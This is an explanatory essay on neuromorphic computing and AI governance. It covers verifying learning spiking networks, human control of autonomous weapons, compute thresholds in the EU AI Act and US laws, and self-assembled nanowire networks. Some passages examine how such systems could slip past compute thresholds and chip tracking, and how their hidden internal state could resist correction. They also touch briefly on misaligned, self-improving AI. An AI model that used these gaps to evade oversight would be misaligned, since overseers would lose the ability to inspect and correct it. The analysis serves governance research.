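Capping individual weights is not enough, because a neuron with 100 active inputs could gain 0.1 on each of them, for a total of 10, which is ten times its threshold. Engineers would also have to limit the total. In the format the Delft team used, Loihi already restricts each weight to 64 values, from −256 to 248, but that range allows every network the chip can run in this format, including bad ones.

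Another safeguard is to reload the tested weights before each flight. This stops drift from building up across flights, but it also erases anything useful the drone has learned. A manufacturer could instead test the learned weights after each flight and keep them if they pass, which amounts to releasing a new version every time. Resets also don't prevent changes during a flight, and the synapse above took only ten seconds to change.

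Formal checking can cover weights that no test flight has tried, much as a proof about Samuel's program could cover every set of weights it might learn. Take a leaky neuron that keeps 0.9 of its voltage at each step and has a threshold of 1. Suppose it receives a steady input, and learning can set the strength, or weight, of that input anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. At 0.25 the neuron first fires at step five, and at 0.35 it first fires at step four. A larger weight never delays the first spike, so these two calculations show that the neuron will first fire at step four or five for every weight that learning could reach.

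Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted methods of this kind to spiking networks. They addressed altered inputs rather than altered weights, because an attacker can make a network fail by changing its input slightly. Their training method reduced errors under attack by up to 37.7% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.7%. With such methods, the possible range tends to widen with every layer. After several layers, the guarantee may be only that the neuron fires at some time or never, which is useless because it rules nothing out.

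Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, try to check networks piece by piece by describing small groups of neurons with contracts. A contract states that if a group's inputs meet certain conditions, its outputs will meet others. A checker can then reason about the whole network from these contracts. They expect the approach to give formal proofs for medium-sized networks but to allow only testing for large ones.

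The obstacle is usually called *state space explosion*. If each neuron's voltage could take only ten values, the number of possible voltage combinations for the 7,200 neurons that handle one corner of the Delft drone's image would be a 1 followed by 7,200 zeros. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) identifies this as a limitation that earlier methods share, and tries to reduce it with quotient abstraction, which treats states that behave alike as a single state.

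Nobody can yet prove much about a learning network as large as the Delft one, so a cautious designer would let only a small part of it learn. The 36-weight controller is an obvious candidate because its output is a weighted sum, so engineers can calculate the most that a capped change to its weights could alter the thrust. All these safeguards also require engineers to read and rewrite the weights, which a digital chip allows but some self-assembled hardware does not. A proof about the network also would not have helped the drone land in the dark.

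### When the radio link is cut

Pilots control many military drones by radio, which an enemy can jam. A drone that processes images on board, instead of relying on a pilot to interpret them, can carry on when its radio is jammed. The Delft drone is not a weapon and cannot recognise a target, although the preprint by Paredes-Vallés and colleagues lists two American military research offices among its funders. But it shows how little power on-board vision can use. Conventional hardware for large neural networks can draw tens of watts and weigh hundreds of grams, so neuromorphic chips might eventually bring similar abilities to drones too small to carry that hardware.

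Once the link to an armed drone fails, nobody can correct it or call it back. It will land, fly home or continue the attack, depending on what its designers chose beforehand. The battery will end the flight within minutes, but a strike takes seconds. Control can be lost this way without any learning or misalignment, and the harm to anyone the drone hits by mistake is irreversible.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention in those steps. The person who activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The definition covers any weapon that works this way, whether it uses a spiking chip, a conventional chip or no AI at all. International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and requires armed forces to distinguish civilians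 from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

States have spent more than a decade discussing further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

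Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Some observers now want to move the talks out of the convention.

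Nearly everyone in the talks supports human control, partly because they mean different things by it. The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that weapons comply with the law of armed conflict, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

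This does not necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. Turkey stated for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander could exercise all control before launch, for example by choosing the area, time limit and type of target, and losing the radio link would not breach the requirement. Austria told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Taken literally, that would mean a weapon must break off its attack when the link fails. Austria also complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

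In a working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also supported requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon that kept learning after release would have trouble meeting these conditions, because a commander's expectations would be based on tests done before its weights changed. Fixed weights would avoid that problem, and tight caps on learning might reduce it.

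The parties have until 2028 to agree on what human control requires. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

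## Computers with a billion artificial neurons, and laws that count operations

The Delft drone carried 28,800 artificial neurons. The largest neuromorphic computers link hundreds or thousands of chips and have room for billions of neurons, and their makers compare them to the brains of owls and monkeys. Lawmakers also judge AI by size, but they count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The neuron count makes today's neuromorphic computers look more capable than they are, and counting operations could lead lawmakers to underestimate a future one.

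### The largest machines

Intel (2024) put 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, successors to the drone's chip, into a case the size of a microwave oven. The machine, Hala Point, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. Intel compares its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain but says Hala Point is not intended for modelling brains. The first one went to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where researchers planned to use it for problems in physics and computer science.

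Researchers have published results from Loihi 2 systems much smaller than Hala Point. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a language model running on 24 chips. Another project ran a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026). *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes work at Sandia that used Loihi 2 for a standard engineering method, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate, for example, how heat moves through it.

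In 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has 960 of the university's own chips and more than 2 billion neurons. It uses about 2,000 watts and supports over 100 billion synapses, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The university reports that Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek language model to reason, write text and solve mathematics problems. It has also simulated the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales. The university calls the machine a stepping stone to human-like AI, but its announcement includes no test scores to support this. The university also says the neuron count approaches a macaque's, although a macaque has about 6 billion neurons.

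The machine with the most neurons is in Dresden. It has 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips with over five million processor cores and went into operation in April 2025, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). The cores are small, fairly ordinary processors running programs that imitate neurons, so the hardware has no fixed number of neurons. The usual figure of 5 billion assumes 1,000 neurons per core, as Hector Gonzalez of SpiNNcloud, which sells these machines, explained in eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. Fewer fit if each neuron is more realistic. The number of synapses also depends on the program. TU Dresden's announcement gives no figure for power.

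Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. SpiNNcloud offers one of that size, but in June 2026 TU Dresden still called its own machine the world's largest of its kind (*Dresden Science Night 2026*, 2026).

The reported tasks for SpiNNaker2 are also modest. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes work on single chips. A network with 410 neurons learned to read handwritten digits with 96.6% accuracy, and another sorted spoken commands into 12 categories with 91% accuracy. A third recognised hand gestures and used less energy than it would have on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of conventional chip that does most AI work. Sandia has a smaller SpiNNaker2 machine, which can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons. SpiNNcloud (2025) lists nuclear deterrence research among the machine's uses.

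### Why a neuron count says little about ability

A billion neurons with random connections would correctly identify about one handwritten digit in ten, the same as guessing. The 410-neuron network does far better because training has set its connections. A network's abilities depend on its connections, and therefore on the training method and the data.

Intel's efficiency test shows how little neurons do by themselves. Intel ran a network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, about 30 million neurons in total, and fed it random noise. This is a reasonable way to measure the electricity the chips use per operation, but the network had nothing to recognise and no skill to test.

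Spiking networks are also hard to train. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that spiking networks struggle to match the best conventional networks, and they think this is partly due to past investment. Conventional networks do well on GPUs, which attracts money for better GPUs, and these improve conventional networks further. A different combination of hardware and algorithm might have done as well with the same investment, but nobody has tested this.

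Bill Dally, chief scientist at the GPU maker Nvidia, argued in a debate that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers, according to Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*. A neuron that signals the number 100 by firing 100 times uses 100 pulses, while an ordinary computer needs only seven binary digits. Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University replied that the intervals between spikes matter in a neural system, not the spikes themselves. A neuron that used intervals would not need 100 pulses to signal 100. Dally's objection is still serious for language models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, but it matters less for a drone's camera, where most pixels detect no change at a given moment.

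Kudithipudi and colleagues call the neuron count only one dimension of scale. They hope for an "AlexNet moment", named after the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet trained on two GPUs, so they think a neuromorphic breakthrough might also come from a small machine. If they are right, a better training method on a few dozen chips would be more of a warning sign than a record neuron count.

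### SpikingBrain, a language model with spikes

Researchers can also give a language model spikes without neuromorphic hardware. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers converted both from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Qwen had been trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the converted models needed only about 150 billion more. This further training ran on hundreds of conventional GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

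The conversion made two separate changes, one of which reduced the work of processing long texts. An ordinary language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In the smaller SpikingBrain model, half the layers look only at nearby text, and the other half keep a compressed running summary. Given a million tokens of input, this model began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. The team measured this speed-up on Nvidia GPUs, and it does not depend on spikes.

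The other change turns the numbers that pass between layers into pulses. The model rounds each number to an integer and can then write it in binary. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it takes two pulses instead of five, which partly answers Dally's objection. Pan and colleagues also removed the leak from their neurons because it made training harder and less stable. Without it, their neurons are much less like nerve cells than the drone's, which respond differently when the same pulses arrive at different intervals.

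On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, the 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain scored 65.8% and Qwen scored 74.2%. The 76-billion-parameter version came closer, with 73.6% against Qwen's 75.3%. Both SpikingBrain models computed with ordinary numbers instead of spikes in these tests. When the team switched on the spikes and stored the weights less precisely, the average over seven tests fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one. The claimed energy saving of 97.7% over 16-bit arithmetic is an estimate based on published figures for single operations, not a measurement of the model running on a neuromorphic chip.

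In April 2026 the team released a successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), made by converting a newer model, Qwen3-4B, in under 7,000 GPU-hours, or nine days on 32 GPUs. It trails Qwen3-4B on most tests, and its savings on neuromorphic hardware are again simulated. It solved 33% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 47% after further training with a stronger model as its teacher. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 77%.

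Qwen3-4B is itself a small model. The leading language models of late 2026, which run on conventional chips, solve research-level mathematics problems and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. No neuromorphic computer has shown anything comparable. Size accounts for part of the gap, as Intel writes of conventional models with trillions of parameters, while Hala Point can hold up to 128 billion synapses. Training compute matters more. Hala Point's top claimed speed at 8-bit precision is about that of ten Nvidia H100s, a GPU from 2022, and AI companies train on tens of thousands of such chips or more.

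### Control of the converted models

Conversion can make a model worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, Qwen3-4B scored 81% and SpikingBrain2.0 scored 69%, even after extra training in following instructions. Pan and colleagues report that the ability degraded substantially without that training. They weren't studying safety, but the result suggests that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might refuse fewer of them after conversion. Tests of the original wouldn't reveal this, so a developer would have to repeat them on the spiking version.

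Operators can correct these models by retraining them, about as well as they can any other language model, and can stop the machines by cutting the power. A program written for Hala Point could also spread to few other machines, because Intel shares its Loihi systems only with research partners. SpikingBrain is easier to copy because its code is public and the team ran a version with 1 billion parameters on an ordinary desktop processor.

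Learning after release would complicate this. Zhejiang University advertises real-time learning on its chips, and Intel hopes for language models that learn continuously from new data. Such a model would drift from its tested version, as a learning drone would, but over a much wider range of behaviour.

### Thresholds for training

Lawmakers wanted a way to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them thoroughly, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Two of these calculate the model's output, and four work out how to change the weights:

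operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. Converting it into the smaller SpikingBrain model took about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% as many.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These are arithmetic steps on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but can argue that its model is an exception. Training Qwen2.5-7B took about one-thirteenth as many operations as the threshold.

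California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both follow President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

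Hala Point is far below that speed. Intel claims up to 20 quadrillion operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶, so reaching the EU threshold would take

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is about 16 years. Real training runs more slowly than a machine's theoretical peak. SpikingBrain's ran at 23.4% of peak on the MetaX GPUs, and at that rate Hala Point would need 68 years.

In theory, a SpiNNaker2 machine could reach 10²⁵ operations much sooner. SpiNNcloud claims 0.3 quintillion operations a second for a system with 656,640 cores, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. That system would need about 13 months. The Dresden machine has eight times as many cores, so it would need about seven weeks at the same speed per core. Nobody has trained a large language model on it, and doing so would be awkward because each core has only 128 kilobytes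 of fast memory. Still, a neuromorphic computer that could in principle perform 10²⁵ operations within a year already exists, though it's unclear whether those operations would count toward the legal threshold.

### Why a spike is not a floating-point operation

In a conventional network, a unit with 1,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2,000 floating-point operations. In a spiking network, the unit does one addition for each input that sends a pulse and no work for the rest. If engineers have removed nine-tenths of the connections and a tenth of the remaining inputs are active, which is roughly what Intel's efficiency test assumed, the unit performs ten additions. On a digital neuromorphic chip, these are usually integer additions.

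The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers, so under a literal reading the ten integer additions count as zero. They would count as ten under the American laws, which include integer operations. If a regulator counted the conventional computing that the network replaces, the total would be 2,000 operations. On an analogue chip, currents add by merging in a wire, and it is unclear what a regulator would count.

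Intel's figures for Hala Point have the same ambiguity. Intel claims that the machine can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but also that it can process 380 trillion synapses a second, about 50 times fewer. The larger figure probably includes work that the chips skip because a connection is missing or inactive. If each synapse processed counts as one operation, the machine would take over 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations at the lower rate.

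A neuromorphic system could therefore stay below a threshold that an equally capable conventional system would cross, but only if it was trained on neuromorphic hardware. Both generations of SpikingBrain were trained on GPUs with ordinary arithmetic, so nearly all of their training would count toward the thresholds. The spikes save operations only when people use the finished model, which none of these thresholds covers.

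The AI Act's count of operations may also miss learning that happens after release. According to an explanatory recital in the Act, the count covers operations used to improve a model before deployment. If a model was released below the threshold and kept learning for years, it is unclear whether the later operations would count.

Conversion may be the more immediate problem. Suppose a small company converts an open model that is above the EU threshold, using 1% of the original training computation. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. The company would fall well short of that, even though conversion can change how the model behaves. California adds the computation used for later modifications to that of the original training, so its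 law would still cover the converted model if the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations. But the company's revenue would probably be low enough to exempt it from the heaviest duties.

### Rules that would still apply

The EU threshold only creates a presumption. A model below it also qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including a model's test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex also allows estimates of computation based on the cost, duration or energy use of training. For neuromorphic systems, energy use would be a poor guide to computation because they use so little energy.

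Other parts of the Act don't depend on how much computation a system uses. The rules for high-risk uses cover AI in settings such as critical infrastructure, whatever chip it runs on, though many of these rules have yet to take effect. A controller that runs a spiking neural network in a power station could come under them even though it is too narrow to qualify as a general-purpose model. But the Act exempts systems developed only for scientific research or only for military purposes, and most large neuromorphic computers are in research laboratories.

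The best reply to the worry about thresholds is that no neuromorphic system comes close to needing them. Lawmakers who wrote detailed rules for spikes now would be guessing about a technology that may never compete with GPUs. They can also amend the rules later. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when algorithms or hardware become more efficient, and California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

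This reply is convincing for now, but it assumes that regulators would notice a capable system in time. A developer whose system falls below the threshold might not notify anyone, and amending the EU figure takes months because the European Parliament and national governments can object. Counting integer operations, as California does, would be an easy improvement. It would be better to test any model that performs well, however it was trained, though someone would first have to find such models.

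### Tracking the chips

Some proposals try to limit AI by controlling its hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that this is practical because AI chips can be detected and counted, sellers can withhold them, and very few companies can make them. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hide.

Tracking could begin with location. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify where they are. One method is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip is not in China, for example, but it wouldn't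 show what the chip is doing.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check that too. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare these records with the developer's account of its training. The method works only if inspectors know who owns the chips, and if large training runs need so many chips that a sample would probably include some used in the run.

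Neuromorphic chips would mostly fall outside such schemes as currently written. The US export rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 16,000. Hala Point's claimed speed works out at 17 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each Loihi 2 chip, a score of about 140. The whole machine would also be hard to find, because it fits under a desk and uses no more electricity than a kettle.

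This matters little at present, because a hidden Hala Point could do less than a small rack of GPUs. Regulators could also lower the limits if neuromorphic chips became more capable, since all advanced chips come from a few known factories. Lower limits would no longer help if people could make capable hardware cheaply outside those factories. Some researchers hope to do this with networks of nanowires that assemble themselves.

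## Nanowire networks that assemble themselves

Ordinary chips come from a few factories because their parts have to sit in exact positions. Nanowire networks don't need that precision. A researcher drips a liquid full of tiny wires onto a surface, and the wires stay where they fell when the liquid dries. Current can pass between wires where they cross, and these junctions conduct better with use, somewhat as synapses do. No engineer draws the circuit, and nobody can copy it exactly. If such networks ever became capable, people might make them without the factories that chip tracking depends on.

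### From a drop to a network

To make the network in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023) added silver nitrate to selenium wires in a liquid, which turned the wires into silver selenide. They then dripped the mixture over 16 electrodes in a four-by-four grid. Networks of this kind typically contain thousands of wires and even more junctions.

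Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, used silver wires with a thin insulating coating. Where two wires cross, a voltage pushes silver ions through the coating, and the ions build up into a metal filament that joins the wires and makes the junction conduct much better. When the voltage drops, the filament breaks down by itself after a while. Only junctions that are stimulated often therefore stay conductive, which is a form of plasticity.

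The junctions also affect one another. When one starts to conduct, the voltage across its neighbours changes, and they may switch too. *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks* (Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that this collective switching can open a path across the whole network and drastically change its behaviour.

### Training only the readout

Training normally adjusts every connection in a network, but nobody can set the junctions in a nanowire network one by one. Reservoir computing gets around this by leaving the network (the "reservoir") as it is. A computer measures the voltage at several points and learns only how much weight to give each measurement.

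This works because the reservoir mixes each input with traces of earlier ones. Suppose a machine has to distinguish a pulse of 1 followed by silence from silence followed by the same pulse. The inputs add up to 1 in both cases. But if a point in the network keeps half its previous value at each step and adds the new input, it ends at 0.5 when the pulse comes first and at 1 when the pulse comes last. A readout with a threshold of 0.75 can then tell the two apart, although nobody trained that point. A real network has many such points, which fade and respond differently, and training finds the useful ones.

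Zhu and colleagues used this method to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. They turned the brightness of each pixel into a voltage and sent the voltages into one electrode, one per millisecond, so each digit took about 0.8 seconds. While doing this, they recorded the voltage at five other electrodes, which gave 3,920 readings per digit. A conventional computer multiplied these readings by weights to get a score for each of the ten possible digits. The computer updated all 39,200 weights after every training image.

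After 50,000 training images, the system correctly identified 93.4% of 10,000 new images. Most of the improvement came in the first 10,000 training images. It recognised 98.4% of the 1s but slightly under 90% of the 5s and 8s. When the team instead adjusted the weights in batches, going through the training images 100 times, accuracy was only 91.4%.

The nanowires account for only a small part of these scores. A weighted sum of the raw pixels, without nanowires, usually gets about 92% right, and the 410-neuron network on a SpiNNaker2 chip reached 96.6%. The experiment did show that a random tangle of wires preserves enough of an image for a simple readout to recognise it.

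The second experiment tested memory. Zhu and colleagues fed in the repeating sequence 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 9 in varying handwriting, and trained a readout to redraw an earlier digit from the network's electrical state while later digits passed through. The readout redrew ones and sevens best. It had trouble with the nine when it could use only the next three digits, because 1, 4 and 7 follow both the nine and the five. The fourth digit is different in each case, and the redrawn nines became noticeably better when the readout could use it too.

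A readout could do some of this by inference, since anyone who knows the sequence can work out what came before 1, 4, 7, 5. To check for memory, the team replaced a part of the signal that carried traces of earlier digits with a part that didn't. The drawings got worse, which suggests that the junctions had kept some trace of earlier input.

### One equation for the whole network

By 2025, researchers could describe such a network better, though the tasks were still simple. Milano and colleagues found that a single equation captures how the conductance of a whole network changes. They write g for the network's conductance on a scale from 0 to 1:

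dg/dt = P(1 − g) − D·g

P is the rate at which conducting paths form and D is the rate at which they break. A higher voltage raises P and lowers D. If the voltage stays constant, g settles where the two processes balance, at P/(P + D). If P is 0.03 per second and D is 0.01 per second, g settles at 0.75, and its distance from that value shrinks in proportion to exp(−0.04t). After 100 seconds, less than 2% of the original distance remains, so two networks that started in very different states would have almost the same conductance.

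Milano and colleagues report that the network's state depends only on the recent history of the voltage, although they would need to try more starting conditions to be certain that it always settles into the same state.

The full equation has two more terms, for noise and for sudden jumps. In a recording of more than four hours at constant voltage, the conductance jumped about once every 12 seconds. The jumps probably happen when one or a few junctions connect or disconnect whole regions of the network. Jumps became about seven times rarer with each doubling in size.

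An engineer can therefore predict the network's average behaviour and how often it will jump away from that average, but not when the next jump will come. The Delft drone is more predictable, because its spikes can be replayed exactly on a desktop computer. The equation also describes only the network's total conductance, and Milano and colleagues write that the interactions behind that total are "hidden to the external observer".

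They used the equation to study how noise affects standard tests of reservoir computing, such as turning one waveform into another. Zhu and colleagues mention language processing as a possible future use, but that is much harder than reading digits or reshaping waves.

### Why two researchers were worried

Rager and Webster argued in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (2023) that AI safety researchers should already be studying this hardware, though it was even less developed then than it is now. Safety research concentrates on software, and methods for inspecting software might no longer be enough if AI moved to cheap, efficient hardware that worked differently.

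Every drop dries into a different arrangement. Rager and Webster give this as a reason production could be cheap, since many different arrangements can serve as a starting point for training. But the same variety would make testing harder. A car manufacturer can test one copy of its software and learn something about every car that runs it. With nanowire networks, the manufacturer would have to test each device separately. A correction that worked on one device might do nothing on the next, or make it worse.

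Reservoir computing treats the network as a black box, and Rager and Webster worry that putting such an unknown structure inside an AI system makes the system's decisions hard to explain. At present this worry only partly applies. In the digit experiment, the wires were hard to read, but nobody had trained them. All the learning was in 39,200 weights on an ordinary computer, where anyone could read, change or delete them.

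The problem would become much more serious if engineers found a way to store learning in the junctions. Two junctions in a row with resistances of 1 and 3 have the same total resistance as two with resistances of 2 and 2, so a measurement from outside can't tell them apart. Sixteen electrodes form 120 pairs, so if the junctions behaved like fixed resistors, an engineer could obtain at most 120 independent measurements of a network with thousands of unknown values. A network with 10,000 junctions would need at least 142 electrodes to provide as many measurements as unknowns. Watching the readings change over time would reveal more, but noise and jumps would blur them. Zhu and colleagues computed how information flows through individual parts of a simulated network, but they acknowledge that this isn't feasible on the physical device because it has too few electrodes.

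Rager and Webster think long-term memory is the development to watch. Present networks have mostly short-term memory, which Rager and Webster think makes them less likely to be able to keep improving themselves over long periods. Networks with long-term memory would support feedback loops during training, and this might raise the risk of misaligned AI. Rager and Webster don't explain in detail how the loops would produce a wrong goal, and long-term memory alone would not produce one.

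Long-term memory would also make the machine harder to correct. Engineers can reset a network that forgets by holding it at a low voltage long enough to erase most of what it has learned. They did not have to design this safeguard, but they will want to remove it, because a machine that forgets everything within minutes is not much use for most jobs.

Rager and Webster's last main concern is that people might be able to make these networks on a workbench. Companies might then sell kits to researchers and later to hobbyists. More people would experiment, governments would find it harder to monitor them, and one careless person could do harm that everyone else had avoided. Rager and Webster compare this to the problems of biosafety and 3D-printed weapons.

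Cheap manufacture would matter only if the networks were also capable, and Rager and Webster offer little evidence of this. They write that the hardware's physical scalability is already comparable to that of a modern GPU. But by their own figures, the nanowire network they chose has 160 million nodes and the GPU has 54 billion, about 340 times as many. A node count is also as poor a measure of ability as a neuron count. When Rager and Webster posted their analysis on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how competitive these approaches were.

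### Four objections and their replies

Rager and Webster considered four objections to their own argument. One was that the hardware is developing so slowly that other technologies will determine the course of AI before this hardware becomes practical. They replied that nobody had published a forecast, and invited experts to make one. This objection is stronger now, because conventional systems have improved enormously, while the nanowire work of 2025 was still about understanding how the network behaves.

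Another objection is that ordinary computers may be able to simulate these networks, in which case existing safety research would still apply. Rager and Webster answered that simulating large physical systems is often infeasible, and that even a perfect simulation would need new methods of interpretation. The equation from Milano and colleagues partly supports both sides. Using it to simulate a network's total conductance takes little computing power, but two networks with the same total could have stored different things. Simulating a particular device would require a map of its junctions, which engineers cannot get from outside the device.

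They also conceded that no experiment had shown a network usefully reorganising itself while it ran, so research on the dangers might not be worthwhile. As far as they knew, no training method relied only on changing the junctions and wires. They called the rate of progress highly uncertain and again asked for a proper assessment. They expected engineers to begin with physics-aware training. In this method, a digital computer feeds adjustable signals into a physical system along with the data, and tunes those signals until the output is right. Other researchers had already used it to make crystals and microphones classify images and sounds. Because a digital computer finds the settings, engineers would at least have a record of them.

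The remaining objection is that these networks may never be easy to make outside specialised laboratories. Rager and Webster agreed that this would be true if making them strictly required expensive equipment, such as electron microscopes or the tools for lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. But they pointed to molecular biology, where techniques that once needed the best laboratories became kits that anyone can buy.

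The device Zhu and colleagues built suggests that the drop is the easy part. They made their platinum electrodes by lithography and needed laboratory instruments to send signals in and measure the output. A hobbyist could perhaps buy the electrodes ready-made, but each network would still need its own training, because the weights that suit one would not suit another. At 0.8 seconds per digit, training on the 10,000 images that brought accuracy close to its peak would take a little over two hours. That is manageable for a digit reader, but training each device from scratch would be enormously expensive if it needed anything like the knowledge of a large language model.

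### One paragraph in 97 pages

Rager and Webster write that the field neglects safety, citing as evidence a recent 97-page review that gave only one paragraph to misaligned AI. The review, *2022 Roadmap on Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering* (Christensen et al., 2022), does contain such a paragraph in its closing section on ethics. The paragraph describes the "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to control its own further development, perhaps against human interests. It notes that some people doubt this is likely, and that others think even a slight risk deserves serious attention.

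The count is fair if it covers only that scenario. But the same section has paragraphs on AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain and on autonomous vehicles and weapons, and both topics bear on human control. According to the section, neuromorphic technology may make some of these issues more pressing, but they are not unique to it.

A more telling gap is that the section does not discuss hardware whose internal state engineers cannot read, the problem that distinguishes nanowire networks from a language model on a GPU. It attributes opacity to complex patterns in large amounts of data. Among later surveys, *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) outlines sections on materials and devices but none on safety, while *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) has a subsection called "Ethics & Trustworthiness". The number of pages a survey gives to safety is weak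 evidence either way, since most readers would not look for work on misalignment in a review of materials.

### Mortal computation

A machine whose learning is tied to one piece of hardware is easier to control because it cannot send a copy of itself anywhere. Rager and Webster do not discuss this advantage. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks laid much of the foundation for today's AI, calls this kind of hardware-bound computation "mortal."

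Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be made precisely so that the same program does the same thing on every machine. In the abstract of a May 2023 lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), Hinton suggested that engineers could instead let each machine learn to use the quirks of its own circuits, at very low power. The knowledge would work only in those circuits, so "when the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge".

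*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point about analogue chips. Manufacturing always leaves small differences between chips. A learning method can compensate for these, but the result then fits only the chip it was learned on.

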